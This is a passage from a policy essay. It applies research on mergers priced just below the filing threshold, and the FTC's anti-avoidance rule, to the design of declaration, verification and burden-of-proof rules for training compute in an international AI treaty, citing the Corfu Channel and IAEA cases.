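In an invented example with a threshold of $100 million, an analyst leaves out the three bands from $95 million to $110 million and fits a straight line to the other six. The line falls by three deals per band.

| Deal value ($ million) | Expected deals | Actual deals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–85 | 54 | 55 | +1 |
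| 85–90 | 51 | 49 | −2 |
| 90–95 | 48 | 49 | +1 |
| 95–100 | 45 | 63 | +18 |
| 100–105 | 42 | 24 | −18 |
| 105–110 | 39 | 33 | −6 |
| 110–115 | 36 | 37 | +1 |
| 115–120 | 33 | 31 | −2 |
| 120–125 | 30 | 31 | +1 |

There are 18 more deals than expected just below the threshold, an excess of 40%, and 24 fewer than expected just above it. The simplest reading is that companies moved 18 deals below the threshold and abandoned the other six, though they may instead have cut the price of those six by more. The fit leaves out the middle bands because including them would have bent the fitted line towards the excess and hidden part of it.

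The excess could also be due to chance, though if the true expected number is 45, random variation would produce 63 or more in fewer than one year in a hundred. The method needs many cases to distinguish a real excess from chance. With a tenth as many deals, the analyst would expect four or five in that band and find six, which random variation could easily produce.

Another problem is that people like round numbers. A seller may settle for $99 million for reasons that have nothing to do with the FTC, or hold out for exactly $100 million. One year of data isn't enough to distinguish such habits from an effort to avoid filing. If the threshold moves every year, researchers can distinguish them by comparing years, because a habit of pricing at round numbers would stay in the same place.

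### Deals just below the merger threshold

Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more deals than expected just below the reporting threshold. They explain in a post of the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that their data cover American deals from 2001 to 2019, when the threshold rose from $50 million to $90 million. The excess deals moved with the threshold each year.

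The researchers also looked for bunching where it should not exist. Hotel and real estate deals are always exempt, so those companies gain nothing by staying below the line. The researchers found no excess among these deals, and none below the following year's threshold either. These results make it hard to explain the pattern as a preference for certain prices.

Companies seem to get below the line by using contract terms that make the price flexible. These terms are more common in the bunched deals than in other deals, as are purchases of private companies by public ones. One such term is the earnout, a later payment that depends on how well the business does. Suppose both sides think a company is worth about $140 million, a little above the 2026 threshold of $133.9 million. The buyer might offer $128 million in cash and an earnout of up to $15 million. Because nobody knows yet whether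 the business will earn the second payment, the buyer has some discretion over how to value it, and a cautious forecast keeps the deal below the threshold.

Sellers also accept lower prices in these deals, and seem to get other benefits in return. The target's chief executive is more likely to keep a job, the payment is more likely to be all cash, and the buyer agrees to bear more of any loss before claiming damages from the seller. Some buyers also extend the insurance that protects the target's directors from lawsuits. Trading a lower price for such benefits partly changes the real terms of the deal and partly moves value to where the threshold doesn't count it, and the 40% excess includes both effects.

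#### What happened when the threshold rose

Bunching shows only what companies do close to the line. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) used a sudden rule change to study how they behave further below it. In 2000, Congress raised the threshold for reporting mergers from $15 million to $50 million. The change took effect in February 2001, and notifications fell by 70%.

Wollmann compared newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report. Within each group, the study separated mergers between firms in the same industry from all others, because the agencies worry most about mergers between competitors. If the end of the dot-com boom, for instance, had changed same-industry mergers, it should have affected the larger deals too.

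Among the newly exempt deals, investigations fell by about 90% and mergers between competitors rose sharply, but there was no such rise among the larger deals. Wollmann attributes practically all of the increase to companies responding to the loss of scrutiny. If this is right, the old rule had deterred many mergers before anyone proposed them, and these would not have appeared in any count of investigations or court cases.

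#### Deals without a published price

A study that uses deal values can include only the deals whose value is known. In a follow-up paper, *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann examined more than 123,000 American mergers from 1994 to 2011 and found that 59.7% had no published value. Some of these may have been too small to interest anyone, but companies also have a reason to keep quiet about an exempt deal, because publicity could bring it to the agencies' attention. Publishing the price of a reportable deal adds no such risk, since the agencies already know about it.

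The timing fits the second explanation. Deals with and without published values rose and fell together until 2001. After the threshold went up, the number without published values grew by nearly 50% relative to the others. Within this group, mergers between firms in the same industry also increased relative to the rest, as they had among the newly exempt deals in the earlier study.

Wollmann could also estimate some of the missing prices, because public companies must report how much cash they spend on acquisitions each year. If a company spent $60 million on two deals and published a price of $25 million for one, the other must have cost $35 million. Most of the prices recovered this way were between $10 million and $100 million, so the old rule would have caught the majority of these deals, which the new one exempted. Wollmann estimated that exempt mergers within the same industry were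 worth $658 billion in total from 2001 to 2011, including $385 billion in deals without a published price. The $385 billion is less certain than the rest, because Wollmann had to assume that all these deals resemble the few whose prices could be worked out.

Kidney dialysis shows why small deals can matter. Patients need treatment several times a week and can't travel far, so one company can dominate a town by buying a clinic or two. Among dialysis deals after 2001 without a published value, 80.7% were mergers within the industry that were exempt from reporting. Wollmann's separate study of dialysis, *How to Get Away with Merger*, found that the FTC stopped most reportable clinic purchases in highly concentrated local markets but hardly any exempt ones. Where exempt purchases went ahead, more patients went to hospital and fewer survived.

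### Do these deals harm competition?

A critic can accept that deals bunch just below the threshold and still doubt that it matters. Filing costs money, delays the deal by a month and exposes internal documents, so even a company with a harmless deal has reason to avoid it. The agencies investigate only about one in ten reported deals, which suggests that most deals just below the threshold are harmless too. If so, exempting them saves time and legal fees without harming the public.

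The measure of competition is also crude. Wollmann counts two companies as competitors if they have the same industry code, but two pest control firms in different states have the same code without competing for any customers. A rise in mergers within an industry therefore does not necessarily mean a rise in harmful mergers. Still, the loss of scrutiny is hard to dispute. The International Center for Law & Economics, which is generally sceptical of stricter merger control, accepts from the same figures that the agencies apparently did not examine some deals they would once have investigated.

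To test for harm, researchers have looked at how mergers affect rivals. If a merger makes a company more efficient, its rivals should lose business. If it instead removes a competitor, the remaining companies can all charge more, so rivals should gain. Kepler and colleagues found that rivals' share prices rose more when a deal just below the reporting line joined two direct competitors. In retail, the prices of products that rivals also sold jumped after such deals, relative to other products.

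Share prices alone would be weak evidence, because investors may bid up a rival's shares in the hope that someone will buy it next. The retail prices are stronger evidence, though they come from a single sector.

Aggarwal and Baxamusa instead studied deals in which one public company bought another. The target already has a market price and its shareholders vote on the sale, so the two sides can't easily adjust the value to avoid filing. They found no bunching among these deals, so they could compare mergers just below the threshold with those just above it without worrying that companies had chosen their side. Their narrowest comparison used deals within $10 million of the threshold, and another used the 2001 change.

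Companies whose mergers went unreported cut research, patenting and investment more than those whose mergers were reported. Their rivals also cut back, while earning higher profits. The merged companies may have cut research harmlessly by ending duplicate work, but that would not explain why their rivals also did less. Aggarwal and Baxamusa conclude that the savings from not filing can't account for the results.

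These are averages, so they don't show that any particular deal just below the line is harmful, but they undermine the exemption's assumption that such deals are too small to matter. Probably most exempt deals are harmless and a minority do enough damage to affect the average. The agencies can't tell which deals are harmful because nobody has sent them the information.

### Real shrinkage and false reporting

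A firm that reports a size just below a threshold may have stayed small or misreported its size. These are very different problems for a regulator, but the count of firms looks the same in both cases.

Spain's tax authority has a special unit that monitors firms with annual revenue above €6 million more closely. Tax rates are the same above and below that line, so the only benefit of staying below it is less monitoring. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found a clear excess of firms just below €6 million, with a larger excess in industries whose transactions leave more of a paper trail, where closer monitoring is more likely to expose a false return. When they compared firms' reported revenue with reported spending on wages and materials, the pattern fitted false reporting better than a real cut in output.

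French firms take on many extra duties when they reach 50 employees, and an unusual number report having 49. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, treated this mainly as a sign that productive firms had stopped growing, and estimated a substantial cost to the economy. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) later compared the headcounts firms declared with those calculated from payroll records. Much of the excess at 49 disappeared in the payroll figures, which suggests that many of those firms had passed the threshold without declaring it.

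If that is right, the French rule did less economic damage, and firms broke it more often, than it first appeared. The researchers could tell the two explanations apart only because, besides the declared figures, they had a second record of the same quantity that firms kept for another purpose.

The merger studies usually have only one price to examine. A company obeys the law if it really pays less for a business, but not if it hides part of the payment, and American regulators have a rule for telling these cases apart.

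### The rule against avoidance

The FTC's Rule 801.90 covers any transaction or device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" the duty to file. Regulators ignore the device and apply the law to the substance of the deal. The law firm HSF Kramer describes the main cases:

- In the 1980s, several investors had banks buy shares on their behalf, so that neither the investor nor the bank held enough to file. One of them, Donald Trump, agreed to pay $750,000.
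- Beazer, a British construction company, bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers when the threshold was $15 million. A partnership that it had set up bought more. Beazer paid $760,000.
- In 2016 Canon paid Toshiba $6.1 billion for a single non-voting share in its medical business and options on the rest, months before it received clearance to take control. Each company later paid $2.5 million.

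In the most recent case, Edwards Lifesciences, which makes heart devices, bought JC Medical from Genesis MedTech in July 2024 for $115 million plus possible later payments. The initial price was just below the reporting threshold, which was then $119.5 million. Edwards also agreed to invest $25 million in Genesis. The FTC alleged that the two payments were one deal worth at least $140 million, and that Edwards had wanted to avoid the delay of a review.

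Edwards had a particular reason to hurry. One day after closing its unreported deal with Genesis, it moved to buy JenaValve, the only other company testing the same kind of heart valve in the United States, for $945 million, according to the law firm Reed Smith. A court blocked the purchase in January 2026. In July, Edwards and Genesis agreed to pay $12 million over the unreported deal, while denying wrongdoing. Edwards' share came to about $13,870 a day, roughly a quarter of the maximum, according to the National Law Review.

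Before this settlement, HSF Kramer argued that companies may price a deal just below the threshold even if their only reason is to avoid the filing. The FTC's staff seem to take a stricter view. They ask whether the benefit that motivated a structure came from avoiding or delaying the filing, and that would be true of a deal priced at $133 million to avoid it. But the rule then applies the law to the substance of the deal, and a company that has really paid only $133 million has made a deal below the threshold. HSF Kramer's position therefore looks right for an honest price cut. It would not help Edwards if the FTC's account is correct, because the rest of the price was in the other contract.

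#### Nvidia and Groq

The rule is harder to apply when a deal falls outside the law's definitions. In December 2025 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed to pay $20 billion to license the technology of Groq, a smaller chip company. Groq's founder and chief executive, president and main engineers went to work for Nvidia. The price was about 150 times the 2026 reporting threshold, but the companies apparently did not file.

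They had a legal basis for this. The licence is non-exclusive, so Groq can still use the technology and license it to others, and the FTC's notification office has long held that such a licence is not an asset under the HSR rules. Hiring people doesn't require a filing either. In March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia to ask whether it had chosen this structure to escape review. They argued that the licence would be worth much less to anyone else once the engineers who developed the technology had left.

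HSF Kramer thinks Rule 801.90 doesn't apply because Groq still exists and runs its own business, no one secretly holds shares for Nvidia, and the arrangement doesn't later turn into an ordinary takeover. The firm accepts that the answer could be different if a licensor closed down after granting the licence, since the licence would then be exclusive in practice.

This is a fairly persuasive reading of the current rules. It also shows the limit of a rule based on substance, because regulators still have to define what counts as substance. If the law covers only purchases of shares and assets, a buyer can get most of what makes a company valuable without buying either. The better remedy would be to extend the definition to cover a licence combined with the hiring of key staff. The agencies can still investigate the deal, but they have lost the chance to do so before it took effect.

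### What makes bunching worse

The difference between public and private targets is the best evidence that bunching depends on how easily people can adjust the measure. Although both kinds of deal face the same threshold, form and wait, only deals for private companies bunch below the line, apparently because a public company has a visible share price. Payments that the measure doesn't count can also keep a deal below the line. Wollmann notes that the FTC examined past acquisitions by five large technology companies and found that many would have been reportable if the threshold had counted debt, deferred pay and milestone payments.

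The burden of filing matters too. Delay and the exposure of documents are much more likely to change a company's plans than the $35,000 fee, which is less than 0.03% of the price of a deal at the threshold. In the Edwards case, the FTC alleges that the concern was delay. Recent changes to the form could provide a good test of whether paperwork drives bunching. Companies had to use the long form for about a year and could then return to the short one, while the rule that sets the threshold stayed the same. If paperwork does drive bunching, the excess of deals just below the threshold should have grown in 2025 and shrunk again in 2026, though a year may contain too few deals near the threshold to show it.

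Bunching is also more attractive when regulators are unlikely to examine what falls below the line. The agencies can investigate small deals, and HSF Kramer says they routinely do, but Wollmann's figures suggest that an exempt deal is very unlikely to be investigated. Aggarwal and Baxamusa found that companies cut research and investment more after unreported mergers that came before their first reported merger than after those that came later. Their explanation is that once a company has filed, the agencies know about it and watch its smaller deals as well.

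Regulators can create that kind of attention deliberately. For five years under its proposed settlement, Edwards must tell the FTC before buying any stake, at any price, in a company that sells this type of heart valve in the United States or is testing one there. A $115 million price would no longer exempt such a deal from reporting.

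## Adding up split runs and finding undeclared ones

Merger deals bunch below the filing threshold when companies can adjust the price and want to avoid filing. AI developers would have several ways to stay below a declaration threshold of 10^22 FLOP, and the same motive to do so, especially if declaring a run also meant waiting for approval.

| Method | Example (FLOP) | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Train less | One run of 9.5 × 10^21 | None, because this is legal |
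| Train in stages | 9 × 10^21 now and another 9 × 10^21 in three months | Keep a running total for each model |
| Divide the work among affiliates | Three sister companies train 9 × 10^21 each and merge the results | Add up related developers' work on the same model |
| Estimate low | The developer reports 8 × 10^21 for a run of 1.5 × 10^22 | Use the top of the error range and make random checks |

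A treaty also needs a general clause against avoidance, for methods that the drafters didn't foresee.

### Adding up stages and affiliates

EU rules already add up the training stages of one model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that any later training by the original developer, or by others on its behalf, belongs to the same model. This includes fine-tuning for a special purpose. A treaty should also count work done on the developer's behalf, because otherwise a developer could avoid the count by handing the second stage to a contractor.

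*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, also adds the compute from later training to that of the original run. It defines affiliates as companies under common control, but the only thing it adds up across them is revenue. A treaty could use the same definition to add up compute, as long as it counted only work on the same model. Otherwise a company with fifty subsidiaries might have to declare dozens of small, unrelated projects.

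Unrelated companies can also build a model together. According to the law firm Freshfields, the EU guidelines usually give the developer's duties to the coordinator of a consortium, though sometimes to the consortium itself. A treaty should give the duty to whoever plans to combine the parts. The duty should begin before the first part starts training, because nearly all the computation is over by the time the developers merge their models. If the three sister companies in the table were in different countries, no government acting alone would see more than 9 × 10^21 FLOP.

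A running total is harder to keep when a model's new owner doesn't know how much compute went into training it. According to Freshfields, the EU in that case bases its one-third test for modified models on the legal thresholds, using a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. A treaty could assume that an undocumented model had used 10^22 FLOP, the most anyone could have used without declaring it. The new owner would then have to declare any further training, which would give them a good reason to ask the seller for the real figure. Exempting additions below, say, 10^20 FLOP would spare hobbyists from having to declare.

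A fixed limit on each modification is simpler but, like the one-third test, lets several companies add training in turn. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the State Assembly's analysis, fine-tuning such a model would have created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

The treaty must also specify which runs to add up. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) examined all the computation behind Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. Training the final models took less than 4% of that computation, while design work and the search for good settings took 71%. In a project with the same proportions, a count of all chip time would reach 10^22 FLOP even if the final training used only 4 × 10^20 FLOP, which would cost about $400 at the Machine Intelligence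 Research Institute's prices.

Moshi may be an extreme case, because a company that follows a known design needs fewer experiments. But it suggests that a broad count could bring in far more small projects than the ratio of 4.4 in the earlier example implied. A compromise would be to leave discarded experiments out of the count until someone reuses their parameters or output in another model.

### A clause against avoidance

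The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has anti-avoidance rules for chips. Owners may keep small groups of chips outside monitored facilities, but may not link them into a larger cluster or rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring. Governments may not split up or conceal clusters to escape the size limit. The draft also restricts research into training methods designed to evade the compute thresholds. However, its definitions and its article on training contain no rule on whether the compute of successive runs is added together.

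A clause to fill this gap could treat several computations as one run if the developer planned them together to produce one model. Like the American merger rule, it would depend on the substance of the arrangement. It would cover cases that a running total misses, such as a developer training one model with 9 × 10^21 FLOP, using it to write training data, and training a second model on that data with another 9 × 10^21. The two models share no parameters, so neither model's total would include the other's compute.

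The weakness of an anti-avoidance clause is that someone has to establish what the developer planned. A developer may train a model, like the result, and decide months later to continue training it. A running total covers that case without anyone having to investigate motives, so it should be the main rule, with the anti-avoidance clause as a backstop.

### Low estimates and random checks

A developer can produce a low estimate without lying, because utilisation can be uncertain. *Thomson* gives utilisation as 85% plus or minus 1.2 points for continued pre-training, which extends a model's initial training, but 35% plus or minus 16.5 points for the first stage of reinforcement learning. If a developer's central estimate for that reinforcement learning stage is 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, the range is 7.9 × 10^21 to 2.2 × 10^22. A treaty should make the developer use the top figure, or count chip time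 at peak speed so that utilisation doesn't matter.

Exemptions for particular uses would give developers another way to evade the rules. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to predict the weather, which does not count as general-purpose in the EU. If a treaty exempted weather models, some developers would falsely claim to be training them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests treating implausible uses as a warning sign, such as a major AI company claiming to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

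Random checks would help inspectors add up split runs and find undeclared ones. Scher and colleagues' draft allows runs below 10^22 FLOP without oversight, but it has inspectors monitor how the chips in large clusters are used. These inspectors could pick chips and hours at random and ask the operator to show what was running and which model it started from.

A developer would have to split a 10^24 FLOP project into more than 100 parts to keep every part below the declaration threshold. If inspectors examined 3% of small runs at random, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of 100 parts, though they would still have to recognise it as part of a larger project. They would have only a 3% chance of picking a single run with a low estimate.

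### Why a bunching test would be weak

The data for AI models are much poorer than the merger records. Scher and colleagues' count of models above 10^24 FLOP and Epoch AI's count above 10^25 suggest that there were perhaps 17 to 67 models between those thresholds in mid-2025. If they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, two to eight would be less than a factor of 1.3 below 10^25. A 40% excess there, like the one in the merger data, would be only one to three extra models, which could easily be due to chance.

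Errors in the compute estimates would hide even a larger excess. Epoch AI's most accurate estimates are good to within a factor of 3, so models that used nearly the same amount of compute could have estimates that differ by a factor of nearly ten. A 40% excess would then look like about 5%. The number of models on each side of a line is also uncertain. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the EU's general-purpose line, and another 126 that might be above it.

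It is therefore unclear whether any developer has sized a model to stay below the EU's 10^25 line or California's 10^26, and the public figures cannot settle the question. The largest known runs of 2025 were well above both lines, so neither line held back the leading developers. A smaller company training its first large model would have more reason to stop at 9 × 10^24. A change in the rules would provide a better test, because any cluster of models just below the line should move with it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the state's definition, and it must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

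A treaty body would have better data, but only on runs above the declaration threshold, because nobody has to declare smaller ones. If the treaty had a separate, higher inspection threshold at 10^23, the body would have data on runs both above and below it. On the trend up to 2025, the body could expect about 25 to 40 models a year within a factor of 1.3 below the inspection threshold. An excess of 40% would add 10 to 16 models, while random variation is typically five or six, so a year or two of declarations might reveal it.

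#### Accounting for chip time

A second record of the same activity would be more useful than a count of runs, as payroll records were for the French firms with 49 employees. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, inspectors check the register, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation.

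A data centre with 1,000 H100s has 8.76 million chip-hours a year. Suppose the operator can account for 95% of them. At 40% utilisation, the other 438,000 could perform 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is too little for a secret run above a 10^24 FLOP cap, but enough for 62 undeclared runs at the declaration threshold of 10^22 FLOP. To rule out even one such run, the operator would have to account for more than 99.9% of the chip-hours, which seems unrealistic when chips fail and engineers constantly run small tests.

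### Finding chips that nobody has declared

Accounts and random checks cover only chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into preventing misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips out of unmonitored sites, and finding existing hidden capacity. They argue that the search for hidden capacity fails first as thresholds fall. Inspectors can monitor a known chip however small the prohibited run is, and a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. But a smaller run fits in a smaller building, which is harder to distinguish from the many ordinary buildings of that size.

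The 10-megawatt threshold for reliable satellite detection comes from a classifier that found every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. Cooling equipment explains much of the difference. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place because the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket.

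Electricity records have a similar weakness. A cluster of 100 H100s draws about 100 kilowatts, about as much as a mid-sized business, of which there are millions. Even a 10-megawatt site could be mistaken for a cryptocurrency mine or a factory, or could generate its own power.

Sales records show more, but they don't identify every chip's owner. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China without naming the companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. If these chips were as fast as H100s, a thousand of them could reach a 10^24 FLOP cap in 29 days. Knowing who owns a chip also isn't enough to locate it. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers sites with only 15% of the chips,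 although Epoch AI did not look for small sites.

Some of the missing chips may be in the hands of people who want to hide them. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. *The Closing Window* warns that governments might also stockpile chips before a ban begins.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the satellite figure rests on a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The sample includes only four small data centres, so it is weak evidence about where detection fails. But the figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide, and they don't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if someone is. Their general argument seems right even if the exact size is wrong.

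### Registering clusters by size

Inspectors can't see a run's FLOP total from outside a building, but they can count chips. The number of chips determines how quickly a cluster could reach a threshold, so the treaty body can use a register of clusters to identify which sites need close monitoring. Scher and colleagues would register the largest clusters first. The times in the table are based on their assumptions of 50% utilisation and a fast number format.

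| Cluster size (H100s) | Target for registering all larger clusters | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Satellite detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Very useful |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | Day 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Not useful |
| 16 | Year 2 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Not useful |

Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. An unregistered cluster above the size limit would be a breach whatever its chips had been doing, so inspectors who found one would not need to estimate how many FLOP it had used.

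The draft's deadlines are not quite consistent. The treaty text requires governments to register every cluster of more than 16 H100s within 120 days, but the plan in the appendix allows up to two years for clusters of fewer than 100. A cluster of 99 could complete six runs at the cap in that time. For the first two years, the treaty body should therefore be cautious about treating a lack of declarations from small sites as evidence of compliance.

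Owners could also combine clusters that are each too small to require registration. If ten groups of 16 chips could work together over the internet without losing speed, they would reach the cap in 73 days instead of the two years one group would need. The draft's limits on memory and connection speed are meant to make this difficult. *The Closing Window* suggests lowering the size limit if those measures fail, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, though a skilled developer might disguise the transfers.

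### Can chip tracking and whistleblowers fill the gap?

Scher and Thiergart agree that covert data centres may be hard to detect, and conclude that governments should concentrate on tracking chips instead. Chips pass through a narrow supply chain, and tracking them works even if a developer spreads training over many buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that data centres need many other specialised components, so suppliers' records could reveal a site even if its chips were smuggled.

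Koopmanschap and Barten accept part of this. If governments can track every new chip, they only have to search for chips made before the treaty. That hidden stock would also shrink, because AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years. But better algorithms would make the remaining chips more useful. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, after four years one chip could do work that would have taken 81 at the start. Chip tracking therefore closes the gap over time only if the treaty also slows algorithmic progress.

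Whistleblowers could help find chips that are already hidden. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for international checks on clusters of every size down to 16 H100s. That rating looks too generous for the smallest clusters, because fewer people know about them. Suppose each person involved has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is then 87% if 200 people are involved, but just under 10% if only ten are.

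A secret project near the frontier also needs skilled researchers. *The Closing Window* notes that relatively few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if a government recruited many of them. This makes it riskier to train a leading model in secret, even on a small cluster. But it does little to expose a run of 10^22 FLOP, which a doctoral student could manage.

Chip tracking and whistleblowers therefore make a declaration duty credible for developers that use known data centres, and probably for large secret projects, but not for a government that keeps 100 chips in a container, bought them before the treaty and has only people it trusts running them. Lowering the declaration threshold would not help there, because a government willing to hide the chips would not declare the run at any threshold.

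Scher and colleagues also propose paying owners to hand over their chips or move them to monitored sites. A million H100s would cost roughly $31 billion at their 2025 price of about $31,000 each. Private owners and smugglers might accept, which would leave fewer chips for inspectors to search for, but a government that had hidden its chips would probably keep them.

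## Who has to prove what when a declaration is missing

Suppose investigators find a cluster that a government kept hidden, and records show that it trained a model with at least 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The government never declared the run. It now puts the total at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, while a rival says it was above the cap of 10^24, and the logs no longer exist. The missing declaration could matter in three ways:

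- Failing to declare is a breach in itself, even if the run stayed under the cap.
- Silence is evidence of a worse breach. A government that broke the cap had more reason to hide the run than one that stayed below it, so a tribunal can weigh the silence along with everything else.
- Silence triggers a legal presumption. The treaty tells the tribunal to treat the run as above the cap unless the government shows that it wasn't.

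A tribunal can draw an inference from a government's silence even if the treaty doesn't provide for one, but a presumption exists only if the negotiators wrote it into the treaty. If the treaty doesn't separate failing to declare a training run from exceeding the compute cap, governments can easily treat the first as proof of the second.

### Producing evidence and persuading a tribunal

The phrase "burden of proof" covers two duties. The first is to give the tribunal some evidence on the disputed point. The second is to persuade the tribunal, and the party with this duty loses if the tribunal has heard everything and still can't decide. The accuser normally has both duties.

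A presumption can shift to the accused either the duty to produce evidence or the duty to persuade. Suppose the government with the hidden cluster finds its electricity bills. They fit a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, but they fit one above 10^24 about equally well, because the chips may also have spent time running finished models. If the presumption shifted only the duty to produce evidence, the bills satisfy it, and the rival loses because it still had to persuade and didn't. If the presumption also shifted the duty to persuade, the accused government loses on the same evidence. In most civil cases in American federal courts, a presumption shifts only the duty to produce evidence, under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence.

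The usual argument for shifting the burden of proof to a developer accused of not declaring a training run is that the developer has the evidence. It can produce its logs much more easily than a foreign government can reconstruct them. This is a strong reason to make the developer produce evidence, but a weaker reason to make it persuade others that it complied, because an honest developer may have lost its records or never kept good ones.

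### What the Corfu Channel judgment inferred from silence

The leading international case on inference is the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters near the Greek island of Corfu, and 44 sailors died. The court held Albania responsible, although nobody could establish who had laid the mines.

Britain argued that Albania had laid the mines itself, or had colluded with Yugoslavia, or had at least known about them. Britain offered no evidence that Albania had laid them. Its main evidence of collusion was the testimony of a former Yugoslav naval officer, who said he had seen mines loaded onto two Yugoslav ships. The Court found this insufficient, because a charge of "such exceptional gravity" required more certainty. It accepted only the least serious claim, that Albania had known about the mines.

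The Court held that a state's control over its territory does not show that the state knew what happened there, and does not shift the burden of proof to it. But because that control prevents a victim from collecting direct proof, the victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences leave "no room for reasonable doubt". The Court also held that the state may have to give an explanation, and can't simply reply that it knows nothing.

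Much of the evidence concerned how Albania had behaved. It watched the strait closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May. When British minesweepers found the minefield in November, Albania protested about the minesweeping but not about the mines. It didn't notify other countries of the minefield or open an inquiry.

The rest came from experts whom the Court sent to the coast. They calculated that laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, with the nearest mine only 500 metres from land. On a moonless night they had a small, blacked-out motor ship sail past one of the lookout posts, and observers there heard it from 1,800 metres away. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge.

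Albania's failure to notify other countries after the November sweep was therefore evidence that it had known about the mines in October. Its failure to warn the two ships was itself a breach, because lookouts had reported them almost two hours before the first explosion. The Court did not treat either failure as creating a presumption. The failure to notify was only one of several facts it considered, and the experiment on the coast probably did more to rule out an innocent explanation.

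A rival in a compute dispute would be in much the same position as Britain in the Corfu Channel case. It can't enter the data centre, so a tribunal should let it argue from chip purchases, power use and the finished model's abilities. But under the Corfu standard, a missing declaration and suspicious power use would probably not be enough to prove that a run broke the cap.

Tribunals can also draw an adverse inference when a party refuses to hand over a document, meaning they assume it would have hurt that party's case, but they don't have to. Britain cited secrecy when it refused to give the Court the naval orders for the voyage, and the Court drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events themselves showed. Governments will cite secrecy for training logs too. If negotiators want a refusal to count against a party, they should write that into the treaty rather than leave it to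 the judges.

### Undeclared nuclear work in Iran and South Korea

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the longest experience with missing declarations. Countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the agency, which checks that none of it goes into weapons.

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites, and the IAEA began to investigate. Its report of November 2003 described undeclared imports of uranium, enrichment tests and the separation of a little plutonium, all of which Iran should have reported. The agency called these breaches, but said it had so far found no evidence linking them to a weapons programme. Because of Iran's history of concealment, it said, it would need time before it could conclude that the programme was peaceful. The agency therefore didn't treat the concealment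 as proof that Iran wanted a bomb, but it no longer assumed that the programme was peaceful.

In September 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states, found Iran in non-compliance. The finding rested on Iran's failures to declare, so the Board did not have to decide what Iran intended. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. It had taken the agency twelve years to confirm the suspicion.

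The Board found Iran non-compliant for a second time in June 2025, largely because Iran had not credibly explained traces of uranium at places it had never declared. Again, the Board didn't need to find that Iran was building a weapon.

South Korea had also carried out undeclared experiments. In 2004 it told the IAEA that scientists had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000, and the agency established that others had separated plutonium in the early 1980s. The amounts were tiny, about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium and less than a gram of plutonium, but some of the uranium was enriched to 77%, which is close to weapons grade. The IAEA's director general called the failures to report a matter of serious concern. The Board agreed in November 2004, but made no finding of non-compliance and didn't refer the case to the UN Security Council.

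There were good reasons to treat South Korea more gently. It had reported the laser experiments itself after accepting stricter inspection rules, it cooperated with the investigation, and inspectors saw no sign that the work had continued. Iran's undeclared work was far larger and lasted much longer, and Iran's explanations for it changed. These differences affect how strongly a missing declaration suggests a weapons programme, but they don't change the fact that both countries failed to declare. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran IAEA inspections at the time, later criticised the Board for not making a formal finding about South Korea. It is natural to suspect that the Board went easier on South Korea because it was an American ally.

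A compute treaty would be safer if it made the finding of a breach automatic once the facts are clear and limited discretion to the penalty. A government that reports a run it forgot to declare could then get a minor penalty, or none, without member states having to pretend that it broke no rule.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

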